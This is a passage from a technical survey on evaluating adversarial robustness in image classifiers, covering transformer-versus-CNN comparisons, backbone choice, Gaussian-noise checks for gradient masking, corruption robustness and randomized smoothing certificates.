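| ViT-S/16 | transformer | 77.6% | 48.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 75.7% | 39.8% |
| ConvNeXt-S | convolutional | 82.7% | 15.9% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | convolutional | 77.6% | 13.2% |
| Swin-S/4 | transformer | 81.8% | 7.9% |
| ShuffleNet | convolutional | 69.4% | 6.1% |

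ViT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d have the same clean accuracy, so clean accuracy can't explain the 35-point gap between them under attack. ViT-S/16 was pretrained on 14 million extra images, but extra data doesn't seem to be the reason either. Two convolutional networks pretrained on 100 million and 940 million images scored only 6.5% and 8.1% under attack.

Shao and colleagues suggest that transformers rely less on fine detail such as edges than convolutional networks do. To test this, they filtered PGD perturbations to leave only coarse or only fine patterns. With fine patterns at a budget of 0.01, ViT-B/16 kept 33.4% accuracy and ResNet50-32x4d kept 3.3%. With coarse patterns, the ResNet was slightly more accurate, with 59.0% compared with 55.8% for the ViT.

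The table also gives reasons to doubt that being a transformer is what makes a network more robust. Swin-S/4, a transformer that limits self-attention to small windows, scored below ConvNeXt-S and the ResNet. ViT-SAM-B/16 and ViT-B/16 share an architecture, but their scores are 20 points apart because they were trained differently. ViT-SAM's training favours weights whose close neighbours also have a low loss. None of the networks is robust at normal perturbation budgets. At 0.01, or about 2.6/255, no network in the study scored above 0.1% under AutoAttack.

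*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) found that whether transformers or ResNets were more robust depended on pretraining and on the attack. On randomly corrupted images, transformers did worse than ResNets of similar size after training on 1.3 million images, but better against most corruptions after pretraining on 300 million. When attacks could change colour values by at most one level, ResNets pretrained on about 13 million images did better than transformers pretrained on the same number against a single-step attack, but worse against PGD.

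Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found that attacks prepared on one type of network rarely worked on the other. Perturbations computed on transformers lowered the accuracy of ResNets by at most 2.5 points, and those computed on ResNets lowered the accuracy of transformers by at most 0.6 points. A defended transformer tested only with small perturbations computed on a ResNet would therefore look robust even if the defence did nothing.

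### Matching size and training

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that the early studies compared networks of different sizes, trained in different ways. They trained a transformer, DeiT-S (22 million parameters), and a ResNet-50 (25 million) on ImageNet alone for 100 passes. Clean accuracy was almost identical, at 76.8% and 76.9%. Under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001, DeiT-S scored 22.1% and the ResNet 17.8%, a much smaller gap than Shao and colleagues had found. At a budget of 4/255, both scored zero.

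They then gave both networks adversarial training at 4/255. At first, DeiT-S reached only about 4% under a five-step PGD attack. Its usual training distorts and blends the images heavily, and adding attacks on top made them too hard to learn from. When Bai and colleagues introduced the distortions gradually over the first ten passes, its accuracy under the same attack rose to about 44%. These are the final results:

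| Network | Activation function | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 35.50% |

An activation function transforms the signals between layers. ReLU, the usual choice in ResNets, sets negative values to zero, which puts a sharp corner in its graph, while GELU is a smooth curve. Earlier work had found that the corner weakens adversarial training. Replacing ReLU with GELU raised the ResNet's robust accuracy by 9.1 points and closed the gap with the transformer.

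An activation function is part of the network, although Bai and colleagues describe this change as adopting the transformer's training recipe. Their result shows that a network can match DeiT-S under attack without self-attention. It also shows that a small architectural detail can improve robustness more than many new defences do, while barely changing clean accuracy.

A difference in training explained a larger gap in another test, in which an attacker covers up to a tenth of the image with textured patches. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. DeiT-S had been trained on partly covered images through CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. Adding CutMix to ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy to 49.1%.

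Shao and colleagues argue that matched training can be unfair because one recipe can suit some networks better than others, and they prefer to test each network as its own designers tuned it. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) point out that DeiT normally trains for 300 passes over the data, and that cutting this to 100 weakens it. Bai and colleagues' own results support this, since training for 300 passes instead of 100 raised clean accuracy by 3.1 points for DeiT-S but only 1.2 for ResNet-50. Even their adversarial training used partly different recipes, because the ResNet's recipe made DeiT-S much worse and the transformer's optimiser made the ResNet's training collapse.

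### The remaining advantage under distribution shift

DeiT-S kept a clear lead on unusual and corrupted images. Its mean corruption error was 48.0, compared with 57.9 for ResNet-50. Bai and colleagues tried different optimisers, learning-rate schedules and ways of altering the training images, but their best ResNet recipe only lowered the error to 52.3. With 300 training passes, DeiT-S still did better than ResNet-101, which is twice its size and had about the same clean accuracy. Bai and colleagues concluded that the lead came from the transformer's "self-attention-like architectures".

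A transformer differs from a ResNet in several other ways, however. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) tested some of these without adding self-attention. They trained every network with DeiT's full recipe and kept computation similar. They started with a modernised ResNet that had about the same clean accuracy as DeiT-S, then made three changes. They had the network first cut the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, enlarged its filters from 3 × 3 to as much as 11 × 11, and kept only one activation layer and one normalisation layer in each block instead of three of each.

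| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on stylised images | Mean corruption error | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 16.2% | 42.8 | 29.1% |
| Modernised ResNet | 79.7% | 10.6% | 50.1 | 29.1% |
| With patches | 78.5% | 17.0% | 44.3 | 32.0% |
| With all three changes | 79.4% | 18.6% | 42.3 | 33.0% |

The network with all three changes is slightly less accurate than DeiT-S on clean images but does better on every shifted test. So self-attention isn't necessary for this kind of robustness. Cutting the image into patches accounts for much of the improvement, even though it lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points.

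The changes didn't work equally well in all four versions of the ResNet block that Wang and colleagues tried. Keeping only the last of the three activation layers lowered clean accuracy from 79.7% to 79.4% in one version, but from 80.0% to 72.5% in another. The team had to find the best position for the activation layer in each version separately.

To make the comparison fair, Pinto and colleagues instead chose strong convolutional networks and transformers and kept their usual training. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers, did about as well as ViT and Swin, and no network did best on every test. In one experiment, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, and either half was enough to identify the class. Both types of network learned to use the digit, which was the easier half. Their accuracy dropped to around chance when the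 digits were random, but stayed above 95% when the photographs were random.

The dispute has narrowed but continues. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) agrees that early claims often relied on comparing large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) still finds that transformers generally do better on its own measure, which is based on the spatial frequencies a network relies on, and finds no correlation between robustness and the number of parameters. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that most comparisons measure only performance and don't analyse what attention does during adversarial training.

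### Pretrained backbones

Researchers often use adversarial training to adapt a pretrained network, or backbone, to their own task. The backbone's earlier training is then another confounder. The 40 backbones in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, which have 5 to 90 million parameters, show how large its effect can be. Some were pretrained on labelled images, others on unlabelled or captioned ones, and five had already undergone adversarial training.

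The adversarial training used attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and roughly 1,000 to 7,000 images per dataset. The experimenters then tested each adapted network on clean images, on corrupted images and under AutoAttack in three different norms. With six datasets and five tests, there are 30 separate rankings, which they combined in a Borda score:

B(i) = Σᵥ (mᵥ − rankᵥ(i))

Here i is a combination of backbone and training loss, v is one of the 30 rankings, and mᵥ is the lowest rank in it. A combination therefore scores well by beating many others consistently. The 30 accuracies were also added up, and dividing the sum by 30 gives their average.

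After 50 passes through the training data, the best of the 80 combinations was a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet, and adapted with TRADES. Its average accuracy was 66.0%. A convolutional network came first on each of the six datasets, but not all convolutional networks did well. Every purely convolutional entry in the top 35 was a ConvNeXt, while an ordinary ResNet-50 came 64th with classic adversarial training and 65th with TRADES. Networks that mix convolution with attention came second and third, and the best pure transformer came sixth.

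Pretraining had an equally large effect. With TRADES, the transformer ViT-B ranked from 22nd (50.8% average accuracy) to 79th (17.8%), depending on its pretraining. More pretraining data didn't always help. Switching from ordinary ImageNet to ImageNet-22k moved ConvNeXt-B up from 10th to first but moved ViT-B down from 35th to 52nd.

The ranking also changed with the length of training. The ConvNeXt-B that ranked first after 50 passes ranked 57th after five. The top four after five passes were all backbones that had already had adversarial training. A designer who briefly adapts such a backbone with a new loss could easily credit the loss with robustness the backbone already had.

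For anyone testing a defence, the most important result is that the better training loss depended on the backbone:

| Backbone | Classic adversarial training: rank | Average accuracy | TRADES: rank | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoaT (tiny) | 62 | 20.1% | 18 | 52.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-22k | 11 | 53.3% | 1 | 66.0% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-22k | 53 | 29.1% | 52 | 30.7% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially pretrained | 36 | 39.3% | 45 | 32.8% |
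| DeiT-S | 51 | 28.0% | 75 | 22.9% |

Tests on CoaT alone would suggest that TRADES more than doubles average accuracy, while tests on DeiT-S alone would suggest that it does harm. Tuning may explain some of the difference, since each combination was limited to 140 minutes and the experimenters fixed the balance parameter in TRADES at 1. But results for a new defence tested on a single backbone are subject to the same uncertainties.

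### Choosing architectures for a test

*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (November 2026) reports 70.47% accuracy under AutoAttack for a new defence in its main CIFAR-10 comparison, against 68.89% for the best earlier method. On the transformer ViT-B/16, however, every adversarial training method it tried did worse, including the new one. The paper attributes this to a conflict between transformers and adversarial training. The cause may instead be how training begins, because Bai and colleagues' transformer also failed until they changed that.

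A reasonable minimum set of models for ImageNet is a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt and a plain transformer such as ViT or DeiT, with the same pretraining data where possible. ResNet-50 allows comparison with many earlier papers, ConvNeXt is a strong modern convolutional network, and the transformer helps test whether the defence depends on convolution. A Swin or a hybrid network would be a useful fourth. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-28-10 or 34-10 allow comparison with the largest number of published results. Researchers should also report the activation function, since changing it can make a difference of 9 points.

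A defence should be tested on backbones that are independent of one another. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used a ResNet-101, a ConvNeXt-L, a ViT-B/16 and a Swin-L, all adversarially trained at 4/255. It then searched the 24 highest-ranked models in RobustBench's ImageNet track for others, but had to exclude seven because they were the same ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, smaller versions of them, or models built on top of them. A defence that works on several leaderboard entries may therefore have been tested on only one or two designs.

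An unfamiliar backbone is a poor choice as the only test of a defence because nobody knows how it behaves without the defence. Even Bunzel takes references from the closest standard network for defended models with modified networks, such as RaWideResNet and ConvStem-ViT. An unfamiliar backbone may also lack an established training recipe, so a weak baseline could simply be badly trained. Designers introducing a new backbone together with a new defence can train an older defence on the new backbone and try the new defence on a familiar one.

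## Accuracy under random noise as a test of a defence

Networks also differ in how accurately they classify images with random noise. Training on noisy images makes a network somewhat harder to attack, so if a defence includes noise, part of its score may come from the noise alone. Accuracy on noisy images can also help to expose a defence that only interferes with the attack used to test it, because networks that really are harder to attack usually make fewer mistakes on noisy images too.

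### From an error rate to a distance

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) starts with the linear classifier, for which the error rate in noise determines exactly how far an attacker has to move an image to get it misclassified.

Take an image x₀ that the classifier gets right. The decision boundary is flat, so the errors fill the half-space on its far side. Let d be the ℓ2 distance from x₀ to the boundary, and let u be the direction of the shortest path there, written as a vector of length 1. Gaussian noise z adds an independent random number, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to every colour value. The noisy image x₀ + z is an error if the noise moves it further than d in direction u:

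u · z > d

The left-hand side is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. The sum is therefore also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, however many colour values the image has. If μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, then

μ = P(u · z > d) = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Solving for d gives

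d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

The distance is positive for any error rate below one half, because Φ⁻¹(μ) is then negative.

Suppose a linear classifier gets 1% of noisy copies of an image wrong at σ = 0.1, with colour values from 0 to 1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the closest error is at a distance of 2.33σ, or about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or n = 3,072 values, so the typical length of the noise is σ√n = 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the closest error. Almost all of the noise goes in directions that don't affect the classifier's answer, while an attacker moves straight towards the error. With three values instead of 3,072, the typical length of the noise would be only 0.17, which is less than the distance to the closest error.

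This distance grows slowly as the error rate falls. Cutting the rate from one error in a hundred to one in a million only about doubles the distance, from 0.23 to 0.48.

The formula gives an ℓ2 distance, whereas the usual CIFAR-10 budget limits the change to each colour value. If the classifier gives all 3,072 values equal weight, an attacker can cover a distance of 0.23 by changing each value by about 1/255, well within the budget of 8/255. If the classifier relies on a single value, the attacker has to change that value by 59/255. Two classifiers with the same error rate in noise can therefore differ greatly in robustness under the usual attack.

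### What the error rate implies for other classifiers

Neural networks don't have flat decision boundaries, but a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a limit for boundaries of any shape. Let m be the median distance from a noisy copy of x₀ to the nearest error. If the error rate μ is below one half, then

m ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

The two sides are equal when the errors fill a half-space. This follows from a more general form of the theorem, which concerns the share of noisy copies within a distance ε of an error:

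P(distance to nearest error ≤ ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

When ε equals the median distance m, the left-hand side is one half. Since Φ⁻¹(½) = 0, the expression inside Φ is at most zero, which gives the limit on m.

Any classifier that gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1 has errors within a distance of 0.23 of at least half of those copies. To raise the median distance to the nearest error to 0.5, it would need an error rate of at most one in about 3.5 million.

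The theorem applies to noisy images and doesn't guarantee an error near the clean one. A classifier could be right everywhere within 5.71 of x₀ and wrong everywhere beyond. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies would fall outside this ball, so it would make as many mistakes in noise as the linear classifier. A typical noisy copy would be only about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image would be 5.71 from one, 24 times further than with the linear classifier.

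Errors can also be closer to a clean image than the error rate on its noisy copies suggests, because a small pocket of errors may contain hardly any of those copies. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the formula works for real networks.

### How close real networks come to the formula

Ford and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 networks: a standard one, one trained with Gaussian noise, and the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues. They also tested a standard and a noise-trained Inception v3 on ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest misclassified input within a distance of 1.

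Most results were close to the formula's prediction. Noise training and adversarial training both usually increased the distance to the nearest error and the amount of noise a network could tolerate. Noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance, and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance.

The adversarially trained network fit the formula least well, because its nearest errors were further away than its noise tolerance predicted. Better accuracy in noise therefore doesn't seem to explain all the benefit of adversarial training. Part of the difference could come from the attack, since PGD can miss the nearest error and overestimate the distance to it.

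A second experiment tested the isoperimetric limit by running PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each image. All five networks came close to the limit. Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial training helped against attacks that start from noisy CIFAR-10 images mainly because it reduced the error rate in noise.

Conversely, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that increasing the ℓ2 distance to the nearest error provably makes a network more robust to random noise. For many other corruptions, measuring the distance to the nearest error would need a different kind of attack.

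### Noise training as a control

Noise training alone gives moderate adversarial robustness. A defence that adds noise or other random changes to its training images should therefore be compared with the same network trained with the same noise but without the defence's new component. If it were compared with a standard model, the component's measured effect would include the benefit of the noise.

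The control also needs tuning. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on 100 classes of ImageNet. They tested them on the 15 corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich, and searched for the best noise level or attack budget for each method:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
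|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Noise on every image | 92.5% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 46.7% |
| Noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |

Adversarial training is more accurate on corrupted images than noise training that adds noise to every training image, but less accurate than noise training that adds it to only half, so which method appears better depends on the choice of control. However, the test corruptions include Gaussian noise, which gives both noise-trained networks an advantage. Kireev and colleagues therefore present their results only as an illustration.

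Noise training can fail because a network adapts to one noise level. With a fixed σ, nearly all noisy copies lie at about the same distance from the original image, and training does not ensure accuracy at shorter distances. When Kireev and colleagues trained a network at σ = 0.05, its average loss was lowest for noise just below that level and higher for both weaker and stronger noise. Leaving half the training images clean largely solved the problem. Adversarial training didn't have this problem because it searches for the worst change anywhere within the budget.

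Noise training may also help against other corruptions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that further training on noise with a well-chosen σ improved a pretrained ImageNet classifier on blur, weather and digital corruptions. Earlier papers, including Ford and colleagues', had reported little or no such benefit. Comparing a new defence with a model trained on noise with a badly chosen σ would make the defence look better than it is.

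Some defences also add noise when the model is in use. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) describes networks with a built-in noise layer, where more noise (a larger σ) improves robustness but lowers accuracy. Training with the noise layer in place limits the loss of accuracy. *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) found that vision transformers balanced accuracy and robustness better after further training with the random component switched on. A control for such a defence should therefore use the same noise in training and testing.

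The attack also has to account for the randomness. A gradient from a single random draw can point the wrong way, so Athalye and colleagues average the gradient over many draws at each step. If testers do this for the control but not for the defence, the comparison unfairly favours the defence.

### Models with little accuracy left to lose

Poor accuracy on noisy images can make an attack look weak, just as low clean accuracy can, because there are fewer correct answers for the attack to change. This happens when testers report only the further drop in accuracy that the attack causes, and either the defence adds noise to every input or the attacked images are already noisy.

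Ford and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at different noise levels and tested each at the level it was trained on. Noise alone lowered test accuracy from 94.8% at σ = 0.025 to 77.5% at 0.15 and 62.2% at 0.25. A defence that used the strongest noise would therefore leave an attacker about a third fewer correct answers to change than one that used the weakest.

The answers that stay correct in noise are also likely to be the hardest to attack. By the half-space formula, an image that a model gets wrong in 45% of noisy copies at σ = 0.25 is only 0.03 from the boundary, while one it gets wrong in 1% of copies is 0.58 away. Noise turns many borderline images into errors before the attack begins. An attack success rate measured only on images the model got right before the attack excludes them.

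*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) plotted accuracy against attack size for a defence that adds random noise to images. The noise lowered accuracy when attacks were small and raised it when they were large. Such a defence can be worth having if large attacks are likely, but measuring how far accuracy falls under attack would exaggerate its benefit, because its accuracy starts lower. Testers can avoid this by reporting accuracy on clean images, on noisy images without an attack, and under attack.

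### A check for masked gradients

Ford and colleagues propose testing every defence on images with added Gaussian noise. If a defence moves errors further from images, accuracy in noise should usually improve. If accuracy improves only under attack, the attack may have missed errors that are still there. The test takes little compute and doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't interfere with it.

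They applied the test to several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression, reducing the number of colour levels, denoising, and random resizing and padding. None of these improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, although training an ImageNet model on noise did, so the test would have given an early warning about all of them. Athalye and colleagues had reduced accuracy to 0% for a group of input-transformation defences and for the random resizing defence. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues later found more general flaws in defences that randomly transform their inputs, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*.

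The noise in this test is much larger than the attacker's budget. Athalye and colleagues suggest a different random test, which is to draw 100,000 or more random points within the budget and check for errors that the gradient-based attack missed. Errors within the budget can be so rare that even this many draws find none. With the larger noise, errors are common enough to compare error rates between models.

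The test set-up can change the result. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained Inception v3 was 57% accurate under the strongest Gaussian noise when they added the noise directly, but 10% accurate on the benchmark's published JPEG-compressed files. Testers should therefore add the noise themselves. They should also use several noise levels, because *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) warns that one model's advantage over another can disappear when a shift in the data becomes only slightly stronger.

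Passing the check doesn't prove that a defence works. Noise training improves accuracy in noise by design, but gives only moderate robustness to attacks. Li and colleagues tested PLAT, a model trained with a version of Kireev and colleagues' method for resisting corruptions. It averaged 80.3% accuracy on corrupted images and images from other sources, but 0.1% under attack at the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

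A defence can also fail the check and still work. Ford and colleagues found this with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model for MNIST:

| Test | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Random black-and-white specks | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Random warping | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The likely reason is that the adversarially trained model sorts pixels into black and white before it classifies the digit. Suppose it does so at a threshold of 0.5, halfway between black and white. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can't push a fully black pixel past the threshold. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 has no such limit, and pushes about 5% of black pixels past it. Thresholding works on MNIST because the images are almost entirely black and white, so it wouldn't work on colour photographs.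 Poor accuracy under noise is therefore a reason to try stronger attacks, but only those attacks can show that a defence is broken.

### Corruptions that adversarial training makes worse

Better accuracy in noise doesn't imply better accuracy on other corruptions. Ford and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. When they trained networks on noise, they drew σ at random between 0 and a maximum. The noise column below averages three kinds of noise, and the last column shows results for the most severe loss of contrast.

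| Training | All 15 corruptions | Noise | Fog | Contrast | Severe contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.3% | 58.5% | 90.4% | 92.2% | 85.7% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 77.8% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 55.3% |
| Noise, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2% | 88.1% | 71.5% | 58.9% | 19.4% |
| Noise, σ up to 0.4 | 74.7% | 84.6% | 51.8% | 41.5% | 18.0% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by 19 points in noise, but lowered it by 18 points in fog and 30 under severe loss of contrast. The adversarially trained model's overall average was 4.6 points higher than the standard model's and almost the same as the better noise-trained model's.

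Even the direction of the overall change depends on how researchers average the results. The adversarially trained model has better average accuracy across these 15 corruptions, but its mean corruption error, measured relative to the standard model's, is 14% higher. Its error rate almost triples under loss of contrast, from 7.8% to 23.0%, and large ratios like this one outweigh the improvements on other corruptions.

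*Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) found the same kind of split. An adversarially trained network had a mean corruption error of 1.049, or 1.157 without the three noise corruptions, relative to a standard network's score of 1. If the first average covers the usual 15 corruptions, the adversarially trained network made about 38% fewer errors than the standard one on noise and about 16% more on the other corruptions.

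*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) attributes much of this pattern to spatial frequency. Fine details such as sharp edges and texture have high frequencies, while broad patches of light and dark have low ones. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies, and random noise contains far more high ones. Adversarial training and noise training make a network rely less on fine detail, which helps with noise and many kinds of blur. But fog and loss of contrast mainly affect the low frequencies that the network then depends on.

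To test this, Yin and colleagues filtered noise to keep only some of its frequencies, without changing its overall strength. The standard network made less than half as many errors as the other two when the noise had only the lowest frequencies, but the other two did much better with high frequencies. The explanation is incomplete, though, because training a network on noise with the same frequencies as fog made it less accurate in fog, with a drop from 74.3% to 46.3% in the most severe fog.

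The attack budget used in training also affects accuracy on corrupted images. Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 74.5% of these images correctly after standard training, 82.7% after adversarial training at ε = 1/255, and 73.8% at 8/255. They attribute the decline to the loss of clean accuracy at larger budgets. Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained network improved on average even at 8/255, but it was larger and had different training settings, so neither result can be assumed to hold for adversarial training in general.

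ImageNet results are less favourable. Kireev and colleagues gained less than 1 point on corrupted images from ImageNet-100, even after choosing the best budget. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, trained a pretrained ResNet-50 further on PGD attacks with a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255. They report these error rates, with a plain average over the 15 corruptions:

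| Training | Clean images | Corrupted images | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.87% | 58.06% | 94.06% |
| Adversarial | 32.18% | 71.41% | 70.32% |
| Adversarial, with extra labels | 26.70% | 66.43% | 32.70% |

Adversarial training raised the error rate on corrupted images by 13.4 points, but 11.3 points of this increase were already present on clean images, so the accuracy lost to corruption grew by only 2 points. The change is larger relative to clean accuracy. The standard model's accuracy on corrupted images was 53% of its clean accuracy, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained model. Training with a large budget for only ten passes through the data may also have worsened the results. In a different field, *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports that adversarial training improved performance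 on shifted data.

The third row comes from Amerehi and Healy's own method, which also trains the network to recognise that an image has been attacked. Its accuracy of 67.3% under PGD is surprisingly high, since a more conventional adversarially trained ResNet-50 in Li and colleagues' benchmark scored 32.0% against an attack with only about half the budget. The new method needs testing with AutoAttack and an adaptive attack to rule out gradient masking. Its average corruption error can't show whether masking occurred, because the average mixes noise with fog, contrast and other corruptions on which adversarial training often lowers accuracy anyway. Researchers need separate noise results for this check. A good average can also hide poor results on fog, which matter to someone choosing a model for use in bad weather.

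### Predicting robustness on shifted images

A leaderboard measures accuracy under attack on ordinary test images, and its ranking may not hold when the images change. Li and colleagues used OODRobustBench to attack 706 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, most of them adversarially trained, on images that were corrupted or came from another source. CIFAR-10 models trained at the usual budget lost an average of 18 points of accuracy under attack when the images changed, and ImageNet models lost 27.

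For most changes to the images, robust accuracy on ordinary test images explained more than 90% of the variation in robust accuracy on the changed ones. A defence that does well on the ordinary test therefore usually does well on changed images too. Clean accuracy was a much worse predictor, and on CIFAR-10 it had no clear relationship with robust accuracy on changed images.

The prediction was weaker for noise, fog and loss of contrast, especially among the best models. One adversarially trained model, HAT, had 88.1% clean accuracy and 60.9% robust accuracy on ordinary images, but its robust accuracy fell by 46 points when the images also contained Gaussian noise, compared with 9 points for the average model. Neither score on ordinary images indicated this weakness. Three other versions of HAT didn't have it, so the cause was probably the way the researchers trained that model.

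Adversarial training makes a model's accuracy in random noise, without an attack, easier to predict from its clean accuracy. Miller and colleagues had found only a weak link between clean accuracy and accuracy in Gaussian noise for standard CIFAR-10 models. Among Li and colleagues' adversarially trained models, clean accuracy explained about 80% of the variation in accuracy in noise. To compare a standard model with a defended one, researchers still have to measure accuracy in noise directly, because clean accuracy predicts it poorly for the standard model.

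Robust accuracy on ordinary images can predict robust accuracy on changed images well, even when improving the first barely improves the second. For ImageNet models, 10 more points of robust accuracy on ordinary images brought only about 1 more point in fog. Li and colleagues extended their fitted lines to an imaginary model with perfect robust accuracy on ordinary images, and predicted that it would average 66% on changed CIFAR-10 images and 43% on changed ImageNet images. These predictions extrapolate far beyond any existing model, and a new kind of defence might not follow the same lines.

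Robustness to one attack predicted robustness to others less reliably. It was a fairly good predictor when only the budget or the norm changed, but on CIFAR-10 it was almost unrelated to robustness against attacks that warp the image. One defence ranked 70th against the usual attack but third on a combined score for changed images and unfamiliar attacks. Its accuracy against the unfamiliar attacks averaged 46.2%, compared with 35.8% for the model that ranked first against the usual attack.

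Later papers have begun to report these results separately. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) trains small networks to imitate larger robust ones. It uses OODRobustBench to measure clean and robust accuracy on changed images, as well as robustness to unfamiliar attacks. It also tests attacks that don't use gradients, which helps rule out gradient masking as an explanation for good scores.

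## Certified robustness and the classifier it is built on

Accuracy in random noise directly determines how much robustness randomized smoothing, a certified defence, can prove, whereas it is only a rough guide to how an ordinary network will perform under attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to turn any classifier into one whose answers provably don't change under small ℓ2 perturbations. The proof covers larger perturbations when the original classifier, called the base classifier, recognises noisy images more consistently. A better base classifier can therefore raise certified accuracy even if the smoothing method stays the same.

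### How smoothing certifies an answer

For an image x, the smoothed classifier g gives whichever class the base classifier f chooses most often on noisy copies of x:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + z) = c), where z ~ N(0, σ²I)

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the majority class.
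2. Run it on another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many it assigns to that class.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound p on the true probability of that class. The bound is wrong at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If p is above one half, return the class with a certified radius of R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

An attacker who changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of less than R can't change the smoothed classifier's answer. When σ = 0.5, increasing p from 0.80 to 0.99 increases Φ⁻¹(p) from 0.84 to 2.33 and R from 0.42 to 1.16.

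The proof is simplest with two classes. An attacker who moves the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Among all base classifiers that choose the majority class with probability p before the move, the one that suffers most has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. After the move, it still chooses that class with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other base classifier does at least as well. The formula has the same form as the half-space distance that Ford and colleagues used, but here it is a guarantee for any base classifier, and it applies to the smoothed classifier's answer.

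Certified accuracy at radius r is therefore the share of test images for which the correct class has p of at least Φ(r/σ). At σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.5, this threshold is Φ(2), or 97.7%. An image with p = 0.95 has a certified radius of 0.41 and doesn't count, while one with p = 0.98 has a radius of 0.51 and does. Cohen and colleagues write that to get a robust smoothed classifier, "one need simply make the base classifier classify well under noise," which they did by training it on noisy images.

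They also separated the effect of their method from that of the network. The strongest earlier method they tested used a small ResNet. Smoothing with the same small ResNet certified more images at all but the smallest radii, and smoothing with a 110-layer ResNet did better than the earlier method at every radius. (The earlier method's guarantees are certain, while those from smoothing have a small chance of error.)

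A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but not that it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that chooses the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. Every input then gets a certificate with a radius of 0.34 at σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so it excludes the certificates for inputs this classifier gets wrong.

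### Denoising before classification

Training a large network on noisy images is expensive, and a network trained only on clean images usually does badly in noise. Denoised smoothing gets around this by removing the noise first. The base classifier then has two parts:

f(x + z) = classifier(denoiser(x + z))

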